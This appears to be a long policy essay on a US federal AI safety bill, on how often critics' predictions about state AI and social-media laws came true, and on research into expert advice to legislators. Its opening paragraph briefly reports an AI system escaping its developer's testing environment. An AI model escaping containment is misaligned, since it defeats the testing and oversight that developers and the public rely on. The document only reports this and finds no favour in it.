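Events also influenced the bill. Bullock reports that Trahan agreed to work on the draft because of Mythos. The order against Fable 5 came eight days after the draft's release, and the new emergency powers look like a response to that order, though the sponsors did not say so. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. The escape probably came too late to affect the text much, because the sponsors' 21 July summary already describes the emergency powers and the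 new reporting rules.

The revision won over several critics. Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws and expected it to be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, thought it meaningfully better than the draft. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said it got the balance right, and his praise is more informative because his think tank had attacked SB 1047. But Trahan's office chose these comments for a press release, which did not include ARI's less enthusiastic assessment.

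Bullock had good reason to raise his opinion of the bill, since the sponsors had largely met his main objection. But legislators could learn much more from his long criticism than from his short statement of praise. In the statement, he does not explain how he weighed the loss of the whistleblower section, which he had called a serious defect even in its earlier form. He also does not mention the missing end date, although he had warned in June against locking in an inadequate framework indefinitely.

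### Trahan's rewrite and the new Congress

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, asked for a September markup and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's report on his remarks. That week 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

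Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Obernolte still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

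Trahan was already preparing a different version. Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law, require reporting of more kinds of incident, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

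Letting states keep stricter laws would answer most of the objections to preemption. Preemption's missing end date would matter less, and states could still pass tougher rules as the technology changed. But the drafters would need to specify how to decide which of two laws is stricter. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only for deaths, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered stolen model weights, a judge could call either law stricter.

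The election gave Trahan more freedom in the House than any critic had. In June she had needed a Republican partner, and Obernolte had long wanted preemption. From January her party could pass a bill in the House without him, but it would be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for agreement between the parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trahan may still need Republican votes, and she was preparing to weaken the preemption that Obernolte had wanted in return for his support.

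## How often critics' predictions came true

We will probably never learn whether Bullock's objection to the phrase "specifically regulating" was right, because the sponsors of the federal bill removed the phrase. Other predictions can be checked, because since 2022 Governor Newsom has signed or vetoed bills whose fate people had publicly forecast, and courts have ruled on several state laws about AI and social media that critics had called unconstitutional.

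### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a common measure of forecasting skill. Each prediction has a stated probability, p, and an outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (p − o)² across predictions, so lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

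Suppose a state passes ten AI laws and courts strike down three. A critic who was certain that courts would strike down all ten has no error on three laws and the largest possible error, 1, on the other seven, for a score of 7/10, or 0.70. A critic who gave each law a 30% chance of being struck down scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10, or 0.21.

The critic who gave every law a 30% chance of falling is perfectly calibrated, since three of the ten fell. But identical forecasts don't help a legislator work out which three laws to repair. Suppose another critic gives five of the laws a 60% chance of falling and the other five no chance, and the three that fall are all in the first group. This critic is also calibrated, because three out of five is 60%, and scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²)/10, or 0.12. All of the improvement over the first critic's 0.21 comes from discrimination, the ability to tell which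 laws will fall.

The Brier score also penalizes exaggeration. If a critic believes a bill has a 40% chance of losing in court and says so, the expected score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24. If the critic instead says the bill is certain to lose, the expected score rises to 0.60.

### Which warnings deserve attention

Mowshowitz wanted critics to give the odds of a bill passing as well as the odds of it losing in court. Only about one in eight state AI bills became law in 2025, so most warnings concern bills that will never take effect. If a bill has a 2% chance of passing and a 90% chance of losing in court if it passes, the chance that it becomes law and is then struck down is 1.8%. If another bill has a 75% chance of passing and a 40% chance of then losing in court, that chance is 30%. Someone with time to study only one of them should choose the second, even if critics object more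 loudly to the first.

The same multiplication works for other warnings. On 20 September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk, the market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, put the chance that he would sign the bill at 17% and the chance that it would become law without his signature at 6%, or 23% in all. A related market gave a 12% chance that, if the bill passed, at least two AI organisations would move significant operations out of California and blame it. Multiplying 23% by 12% gives about a 3% chance that the bill would become law and lead to such moves.

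A San Francisco landlord worried about losing tenants needed the 3% figure, but the 12% figure was the relevant one for Newsom because he would decide whether the bill became law.

A bill's odds of becoming law are less useful to anyone who wants to fix it. The odds generally rise as the bill advances, but its text also becomes harder to change. In California, a critic who waits until a bill looks likely to become law may have only the 72 hours before the final vote left.

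### Predictions about Newsom

This section covers predictions about state bills and laws on AI or social media. Each prediction was published before the outcome, and a governor, legislature or court has since acted on the bill or law. Social media laws are included because courts have decided so few cases about AI laws. The predictions come from a small number of prominent disputes, mostly in California, and aren't a random sample, so they can't give a success rate for critics in general.

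Ball made the clearest prediction. In early September 2025 he told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on 29 September, which gives Ball a score of 0.06. Ball was lucky with the date, since by Transformer's account Newsom could have waited until the middle of October. If Newsom had signed the same bill in October, Ball would have scored 0.56.

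SB 1047 attracted more forecasters. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum discussion from before the decision, one participant saw little reason to go above a base rate of about 15%. Others thought Newsom was a special case because he had presidential ambitions and would personally take the blame if he let the bill through. He vetoed it. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.72 for a 15% forecast of a veto, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.05 for Manifold's 77%. One veto can't prove that the base rate was a bad guide, since an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven, but the traders had good reasons for departing from it.

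When a forecast was made can matter as much as the probability it gave. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) shows a final community forecast of 1% from 118 forecasters. The bill was vetoed on 29 September, but the question stayed open until the next day, so the 1% may reflect the news. Metaculus also averages a score over the life of a question, on which a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The community scored 19.9, about the same as giving the right answer a 57% chance throughout.

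### AB 587 and the Design Code

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has published more dated warnings about California's internet bills than most critics. In August 2022, the legislature was about to pass AB 587, which would require large social media companies to tell the state how they defined and moderated hate speech, misinformation and other categories of content. Goldman (2022), in *A Short Explainer of Why California's Mandatory Transparency Bill Is Terrible*, called the bill "likely to be struck down as unconstitutional at substantial taxpayer expense".

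Goldman's prediction looked wrong at first. X, formerly Twitter, sued in September 2023, and that December a federal judge refused to block the law, treating the required reports as factual disclosures. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024. Judge Smith wrote in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that the reports probably violated the First Amendment. According to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the state conceded the point in February 2025 and agreed to pay X $345,576. Companies must still post their terms of service and describe how they moderate content. Goldman thinks some of the remaining requirements are also unconstitutional, but X dropped its challenge to them in the settlement.

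Goldman's prediction was mostly right about the result but less accurate about the reason. The judges objected that the state was forcing companies to express opinions on divisive subjects. Goldman writes in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that he would have preferred a ruling that such reports put pressure on companies' editorial choices. This could matter for AI safety bills because an AI developer challenging a disclosure law could more easily use a rule against compelled opinions than one that protects editors.

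Goldman's warnings about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code are much harder to score. The legislature passed it unanimously in 2022. If children are likely to use an online service, the law requires the service to assess risks to them, estimate users' ages and limit what it does with children's data. *Will California Eliminate Anonymous Web Browsing?* argued that an early version of the bill might conflict with a federal privacy law, exceed the legislature's authority and burden interstate commerce, and it raised free speech more briefly. Goldman also complained that nobody knew what "dark patterns" meant (roughly, designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make).

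A federal judge has blocked the whole law twice, and an appeals court has narrowed the order both times. The latest appeals ruling, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), kept the block on the rules about dark patterns and the use of children's data because they were too vague. It lifted the block on the requirement to estimate ages, which had been close to the centre of Goldman's case. NetChoice, the trade association that sued, had challenged that requirement as a whole rather than as applied to one company, but had not shown how it would work across the many businesses it covers. NetChoice can try again with better evidence. An earlier ruling against the risk assessments still stands.

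Goldman was right about dark patterns, but his main objection is still undecided. A critic who lists enough objections will often see one succeed, so there is reason to ask critics which objection they think is strongest.

Supporters and opponents disagreed about who had won. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* (2026) concluded that the court had in effect found most of the law unconstitutional. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called the decision "a huge win" for children. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) more accurately described a split ruling and warned that the law might stay unenforceable for some time. A critic's forecast of an 80% chance that the code would be struck down would score 0.04 under Techdirt's reading and 0.64 under Common Sense Media's.

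Goldman also made practical predictions in *A Short Explainer of How California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Bill*, where he wrote that every site would have to check everyone's age and that the only profitable course would be to shut minors out. The court orders have prevented a proper test of these predictions. Tech Policy Press' *A Bill Designed to Protect Kids Could Change the Internet* (2022) replied that age checks had not spread in Britain in the first year of the code that California's was modelled on. That is some evidence against him, but he had already pointed out that British regulators reward companies for trying, while American law generally does not.

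### Election deepfakes and Colorado

Two California laws of 2024 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of election candidates. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive ones, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label them. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos about politicians, sued on 17 September 2024, arguing that the laws violated free speech. A lawsuit resembles a forecast in that it commits the plaintiff to a claim that a judge can reject, but people sometimes file cases they expect to lose.

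Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, Goldman (2024) agreed with the result but told readers to wait for the appeals court before getting too invested in it. He was more careful here than in his warnings about the 2022 bills.

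In August 2025 Judge Mendez struck down both laws. He found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The law had exempted satirists who labelled their work, but Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that he thought it both censored and compelled speech.

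AB 2655 was struck down for another reason. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* quotes a report that Mendez declined to rule on the free speech arguments and relied instead on federal rules, mainly Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* records that the two sides were still filing briefs in early 2026. Anyone who predicted that AB 2655 would be struck down was right, at least for now, but Mendez's ruling leaves open whether it violates free speech.

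No court ruled on Colorado's AI Act, the 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. Lawmakers postponed it until June 2026, and in autumn 2025 MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* predicted that lawmakers would probably scale it back before it took effect. In April 2026 xAI sued the state, arguing that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" and that terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It accused the state of making developers discriminate while permitting discrimination that promotes diversity, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

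Three days later the court suspended the case without considering the merits, though PulseAugur's *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit* makes this look like a victory for xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that Colorado's attorney general had joined the request for the pause because legislators might replace the law. MultiState was right, and legislators replaced it with what PulseAugur describes as a disclosure law that begins in January 2027. Nobody knows whether a court would have accepted xAI's argument that building a model is speech. The answer would matter a great deal to any bill that licensed AI developers.

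| Prediction | Stated confidence | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53 by end of September | 75% | Signed 29 September | Right, score 0.06 |
| Manifold, 2024: SB 1047 becomes law | 23% | Vetoed | Score 0.05 |
| Goldman, 2022: courts strike down AB 587 | "Likely" | State gave up the main reports | Mostly right |
| Goldman, 2022: Design Code has several legal faults | None | Some rules blocked, others released | Undecided |
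| Kohls, 2024: AB 2839 violates free speech | None | Struck down on that ground | Right in the trial court |
| Kohls, 2024: AB 2655 violates free speech | None | Struck down on another ground, appealed | No verdict on the reason |
| MultiState, 2025: Colorado scales back its AI Act | "Likely" | Replaced in 2026 | Right |
| xAI, 2026: Colorado's act violates free speech | None | Paused, then replaced | No verdict |

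The critics did well, but the court cases are less independent than they look. The same three appeals judges decided the AB 587 case and both Design Code appeals, and Mendez decided both deepfake cases. A critic who understood how these four judges thought about online speech could have predicted all of these rulings well without being good at predicting how other courts would rule. Challenged laws sometimes survive. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, reports that in September 2025 the appeals court upheld a California law on children's social media addiction. She is a lawyer for Common Sense Media, which supports such laws.

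There are also too few predictions to show much about anyone's skill, since no critic in the table has more than two verdicts. If a critic claims to be right 70% of the time about whether laws will be struck down, and a sceptic thinks the rate is closer to 50%, it would take about 25 independent verdicts before the gap between those rates was larger than luck would usually produce.

### Why so few warnings get a verdict

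Most critics give no probabilities, which makes their predictions hard to score. A critic who says a court will "likely" strike down a law could mean 55% or 90%. If the law survives, the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.30 for the first forecast and 0.81 for the second. Stronger phrases such as "blatantly unconstitutional" may not be forecasts at all.

Most bills also fail to become law, so predictions about their effects can't be tested. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody will find out whether two AI organisations would have left California over it. One Manifold question could still be resolved after the veto, because it was about whether anybody would release an open model by January 2027 that the bill would have covered. Traders gave that a 61% chance. But even such a release would not show whether the bill would have deterred the developer.

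A critic's warning may be correct and useful without coming true, because amendments can remove the fault it described. Amendments also make it harder to say what counts as the same bill. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would have resolved to yes only for a "substantively similar" version. The rules of a rival market on Polymarket, as copied in Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?*, had no such condition. If Newsom had signed a heavily weakened version, a forecast that the bill would become law could have been wrong on Manifold and right on Polymarket.

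Courts rule on whether an enacted law is constitutional only if someone sues. Goldman says that other large internet companies apparently planned to comply with AB 587. If X had done the same, no court would have tested his prediction, and the state would still be collecting the reports. Lawsuits are also slow, and few legislators can wait for the outcome to learn which critics to trust. X's case over AB 587 took nearly a year and a half to settle, and the Design Code case was still going more than three years after NetChoice filed it.

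A prediction that a law will drive away investment is harder to check than a constitutional claim, which a court eventually upholds or rejects. Checking it requires knowing how much investment there would have been without the law. If investment rises anyway, the critic can say that it would have risen faster, and supporters can just as easily attribute a fall to other causes.

Supporters' predictions that a law will prevent a disaster are also hard to test. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and a good safety law would halve it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it. Because these chances are so close, ten years without a catastrophe would give legislators very little evidence of whether the law worked.

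Predictions about whether a law is workable are easier to test, if critics make them specific enough. Someone who thinks the FRONTIER Act gives its new office too much to do could state the chance that the office will miss the 180-day deadline for the licensing rules. A critic of the Illinois audit law could predict how many large developers will have published an audit summary by the end of 2028. Anyone could check these forecasts without a lawsuit, although the federal one can be tested only if Congress passes the bill with that deadline in it.

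## What studies show about outside expertise in legislatures

A critic's forecast can take years to test, but researchers can find out more quickly whether expert advice matters by briefing a random selection of legislators and comparing what they do with what the others do. The experiments described here dealt with veterans, taxes, education and children rather than AI.

### Briefings on veterans' bills

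In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes an experiment he ran with the veterans' caucus of an unnamed American state legislature. It included 76 members of the lower house and 16 pending bills, none of which the caucus endorsed. For each member, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random, and a caucus staffer explained them in a private meeting. The staffer also gave the member one-page reports covering the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. One report described a bill that would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarship credits, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

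Members cosponsored a bill (publicly signed on to it) 13.5% of the time if they had a briefing on it and 8.1% of the time if they did not. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (2018), the journal version of the study, reports that one of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error and that the briefing on it criticized the bill. The numbers of members below are calculated from the percentages Zelizer reports for this bill.

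| | Briefed | Not briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsored the faulty bill | 13 of 21 (62%) | 43 of 55 (78%) |
| Voted for the faulty bill | 16 of 21 (76%) | 51 of 55 (93%) |
| Cosponsored one of the other 15 bills | 28 of 283 (10%) | 31 of 857 (4%) |

The briefings therefore seem to have increased members' support for the other bills and reduced it for the faulty one. An AI safety group would hope for this effect from an honest critic. But Zelizer warns that he singled this bill out afterwards, and with only 21 briefed members, the drop in support could easily be due to chance.

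The sponsor removed the error after the briefings and only then asked for cosponsors on the House floor, but briefed members were still wary of the bill. Critics of AI bills could have the same effect if they publicise a real mistake and don't mention the amendment that corrects it.

The briefings worked mainly on members who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Among members with an average record of support, a briefing raised the rate of cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%. Among those who rarely supported the sponsor, it made little difference. This pattern was weaker, and could have been due to chance, when Zelizer used members' records from the previous session instead of the current one.

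The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a later study in which legislators who shared an office suite with a briefed colleague also changed their behaviour. Members of this legislature choose their office mates, often friends from neighbouring districts, so the advice probably spread mostly among people who already agreed.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

A year after the first experiment, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether it mattered who gave the briefing. They assigned 29 members to the caucus staffer and 24 to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature. Both presented the same information about veterans' bills.

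Members assigned to the staffer cosponsored 26.7% of the bills they were supposed to hear about, compared with 13.5% for those assigned to the advocate and 16.3% where nobody gave a briefing. However, the staffer's briefings happened to include a disproportionate share of those on two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduced the staffer's effect to four percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be zero. The advocate's effect was about minus one point.

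Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators may trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but after the adjustment, the difference between the two messengers could be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that the advocate had little effect than that the staffer had a large one.

In three further experiments, professional lobbyists emailed about 200 legislators in a northeastern state about education programmes and asked them to tweet their support. Sending a research summary made no measurable difference. Hardly anyone tweeted with or without one, and in the last experiment nobody did, so these results are weak evidence about lobbying in general. The researchers also point out that their lobbyists approached legislators after the text was largely settled. Lobbyists may still influence how a bill is written, which these experiments didn't test.

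### Researchers in Congress and mayors in Brazil

Crowley and colleagues ran a trial in Congress that comes closer to what AI safety groups want to do. In the trial, published in PNAS in 2021, they matched researchers on child and family policy with randomly chosen congressional offices. Those offices later introduced bills that used more research evidence than the comparison group's bills, and their staff said they valued research more.

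There is demand for this kind of help. An earlier pilot matched researchers with ten offices, which made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and policy analysis, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. The review's claim that nobody had previously shown by experiment how to increase the use of evidence in policymaking is too strong, since Zelizer had already published. A bill that cites more research may be no better drafted. SB 1047, for example, drew on plenty of technical knowledge and still contained drafting errors.

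*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, which measured effects on policy itself. The researchers studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention and invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter explained how the letters work and described trials in which the letters had increased tax payments. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

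Hjort and colleagues telephoned the towns 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the comparison group were using reminders, and attending the session had raised the likelihood of using them by roughly ten percentage points. With a standard error of 5.3 points, that effect is of borderline statistical significance. The invitation alone raised adoption by only about four points because most invited mayors did not attend.

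A reminder letter is cheap, uncontroversial and within a mayor's power to send. The researchers chose it partly because it is easy to adopt. A frontier AI law has none of these advantages, and it needs the agreement of two chambers and a governor or president.

The same team ran another experiment on how 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, weigh evidence about preschool programmes. On average, the officials moved towards a study's findings and gave larger studies more weight. One study had 10.9 times as many participants as another, which in a simple statistical model would justify 10.9 times the influence relative to an official's earlier belief, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. About a quarter did not change their minds at all. If experienced politicians underrate something as easy to measure as sample size, they will probably find it even harder to tell a strong argument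 about AI risk from a weak one.

### Lobbying as free labour

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argue that this is because lobbyists mostly give allies the information and labour needed to pursue a goal the allies already have, rather than changing legislators' minds.

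The theory starts from legislators' shortage of time. Suppose an office has 500 spare hours a year and spends 50 of them on an AI bill. A safety group then offers 200 hours of expert work that is useful only for that bill. If the office keeps putting in its own 50 hours, the bill gets 250. If it cuts its own time to 20 hours, the bill gets 220 and some other cause gains 30. Either way, the bill gets much more work without any change in the legislator's opinion of AI. A legislator who opposes the bill would turn the offer down, because she can't use the hours for anything she wants.

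A group should therefore help legislators who already agree with it, and its work should affect how much they do and how well they do it more than how anyone votes. The advocate's failure to win cosponsors fits this prediction. Zelizer's briefings also fit, because they tended to work on like-minded members, who may only have needed help with the reading. Congressional fellowships are an almost literal example of the subsidy, since an outside programme gives an office a technologist.

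The theory implies that the person most likely to use a critic's work is someone who wants the bill to succeed. The three congressional offices that accepted edits from the Center for AI Policy fit this pattern, as did Wiener when he accepted many of Anthropic's. A critic who wants no bill at all can't subsidise its author but can supply opponents with arguments. Ball's early articles on SB 1047 were useful in this way to people who had no time to read the bill.

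This differs from the theory that a biased adviser is most persuasive when disagreeing with their own side. An unexpected endorsement might persuade a legislator to vote for a bill, but it won't fix a flawed definition in the text. A legislator could reasonably consult a hostile think tank about whether to support a bill and ask a friendly lawyer how to fix it.

The theory doesn't explain every case. Unions and state legislators opposed the preemption clause in the 2026 federal draft without providing free labour to the draft's sponsors, and the clause still changed.

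Research on AI policy itself relies more on interviews. Kevin Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asked 17 experts how industry influences American AI rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which happens before there is any text to criticise. These are opinions rather than measured effects, but they suggest that critics who wait for a finished bill start after industry has already had influence.

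### Bills that outsiders write

Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, studied California bills from 1993 to 2014. Bills with outside sponsors made up 40% of those introduced and more than 60% of those that became law. The other 60% of bills accounted for less than 40% of the laws, so a sponsored bill was more than twice as likely to pass.

The connection between group-written bills and passage doesn't prove that outsiders write better bills. Groups may choose popular ideas and influential legislators to introduce them, and they keep lobbying for a bill after its introduction. Kroeger still found the connection when she compared similar bills, but no comparison can account for everything a group knows about a bill's prospects. She also found that legislators rely less on group bills as they gain experience, which suggests that the bills partly make up for new members' inexperience.

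The records also have gaps. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that California legislators name sponsors voluntarily and that groups that might embarrass a bill's author sometimes don't disclose their role. A count based on committee analyses therefore misses some outside bills, perhaps including the most controversial.

According to KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups*, the California legislature's lawyers also unofficially draft bills for some interest groups at public expense. An AI safety group with the right contacts in Sacramento may therefore be able to get professional help writing a bill without handing it over.

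Copied model bills have a worse reputation. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared the text of state bills with model legislation. They found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from models. More than 2,100 of these, or about 21%, had become law, a respectable rate for state bills. The investigation did not measure the bills' quality.

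The best-known source of such model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative legislators together with companies. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that legislators with less time, staff and experience were more likely to use ALEC's text. These legislators are also the least able to check it. In 2011 a Florida legislator introduced a corporate tax measure that still contained ALEC's mission statement. She withdrew it and filed another without the statement.

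AI laws now spread in a similar way. The federal draft, for example, copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word. A mistake in the first state's text can end up in several laws, so early criticism of a model bill is more valuable than the same criticism of one state's copy.

Congress is harder for outsiders to write for. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, published in two parts in 2013 and 2014, Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staffers from both parties and both chambers. In the second part, they report that only 9% identified academics as significant drafters, the same share as for individual constituents. They call the Legislative Counsel's lawyers the primary drafters of text and describe a disconnect between text and policy. The staffers kept bringing up personnel and procedure, which they thought shaped a statute's details more than the courts' rules of interpretation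 did. These are the staffers' own accounts, from before there were many AI safety groups, but the description fits the FRONTIER Act, which may have lost its whistleblower section because of committee boundaries.

In California, the policy committee stage may be the best time to offer outside evidence. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* draws on interviews with 24 legislators, staff and experts involved in health policy, who thought nonpartisan research was used mostly in those committees and too little in the rest of the process. SB 1047's history is consistent with their view, since policy committees corrected some of its worst faults.

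### Permanent reviewers

A volunteer critic may not notice a bill in time, so some governments pay people to review every important one. Sweden's Council on Legislation, founded in 1909, consists of serving and retired judges from the country's two highest courts. The government normally has to ask the council for its opinion on important bills before sending them to parliament.

Under Sweden's constitution, the judges consider whether a bill fits the constitution and the rest of the law, whether its provisions fit together, and whether it respects legal certainty. They also assess whether it is likely to achieve its stated purpose and what problems may arise when officials apply it. This review covers most of what makes a bill constitutional and workable, but politicians still decide whether the bill is wise.

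The council can only advise. Governments generally accept its technical corrections but sometimes override its fundamental objections. In 2018 the council's judges said that a bill to let thousands of young asylum seekers stay in Sweden for their studies had reached the limit of acceptable drafting. Parliament passed it anyway. Within weeks a migration court in Malmö refused to apply part of the new law, but a higher court ruled in September that it could be applied.

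The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, created in 2015, reviews impact assessments, the reports in which officials set out a problem, compare solutions and estimate costs. Some of the Board's members come from outside the Commission. If the Board gives a negative opinion, officials normally have to revise the report and submit it again. In a typical year, roughly a third of first submissions receive a negative opinion.

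The AI Act's assessment was one of them, and the Board gave it a negative opinion in December 2020. Officials substantially revised the assessment, the Board approved the new version in March 2021, and the Commission proposed the act a month later. The Board's complaints were about the case for the law, such as whether the report specified the policy options clearly enough and showed how serious the risks were.

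The Board can usually force officials to rewrite an assessment, but they may leave the proposal itself unchanged. It gave two negative opinions on the assessment for a law about companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains, and the Commission still proposed the law in February 2022.

The timing of the review is a bigger weakness for AI. The 2021 proposal contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added most of those rules in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT changed the debate, and the Commission produced no new impact assessment for them. The Board therefore never reviewed the duties on systemic risk, which Bengio and the other chairs later turned into a code of practice. A permanent reviewer would need to see major amendments as well as the original text.

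The legislature Zelizer studied provides a little evidence on what happens when lawmakers lose a standing source of advice. Its leaders abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs as part of a general reorganisation. The median House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the last session with the committee and 4.7% in the next, with no similar fall for other bills. The committee may have supplied enthusiasm as well as information, so lost expertise may not explain the whole drop.

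### From veterans' bills to AI bills

In both the experiments and the history of AI bills, sympathetic offices used expert help more readily than hostile ones. Both also suggest that a bill can lose support because of a specific fault. Beyond these two points, the experiments and the history are difficult to compare.

Zelizer's legislators heard about bills that almost everyone wanted to like, and none of the 579 lobbyists registered in their state represented veterans. An AI bill attracts companies, unions, investors and safety groups, each with its own experts, so one more briefing would probably matter less. The taxpayer letters had been tested in several trials, but nobody can run a trial of whether a licensing scheme prevents a catastrophe. Party loyalty may also interfere. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022)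 tested how state legislators engaged with material about childhood trauma and found that the effects of adding such evidence differed by party.

Academic research usually takes years, while a policymaker may have only weeks or months to act, according to *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*. In AI, the technology can also change during those months.

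Most of the experiments measured outcomes such as cosponsorships, tweets or mentions of research, rather than whether laws improved. Only the experiment with the faulty veterans' bill tested whether legislators could use advice to tell a bad text from a good one, and its result is based on 21 people.

An experiment on a single AI bill would have the same problem. Suppose a researcher briefed half of a 100-member chamber about a bill that 10% of members would cosponsor anyway. The standard error of the difference between the halves would be six percentage points, so the researcher could not distinguish a five-point effect, like the one Zelizer found, from chance.

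Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, which is enough for a larger study. Researchers could offer free legal and technical review to a random half of the legislators planning such bills. Lawyers and engineers who did not know which offices had received the offer could then count the errors in each introduced bill.
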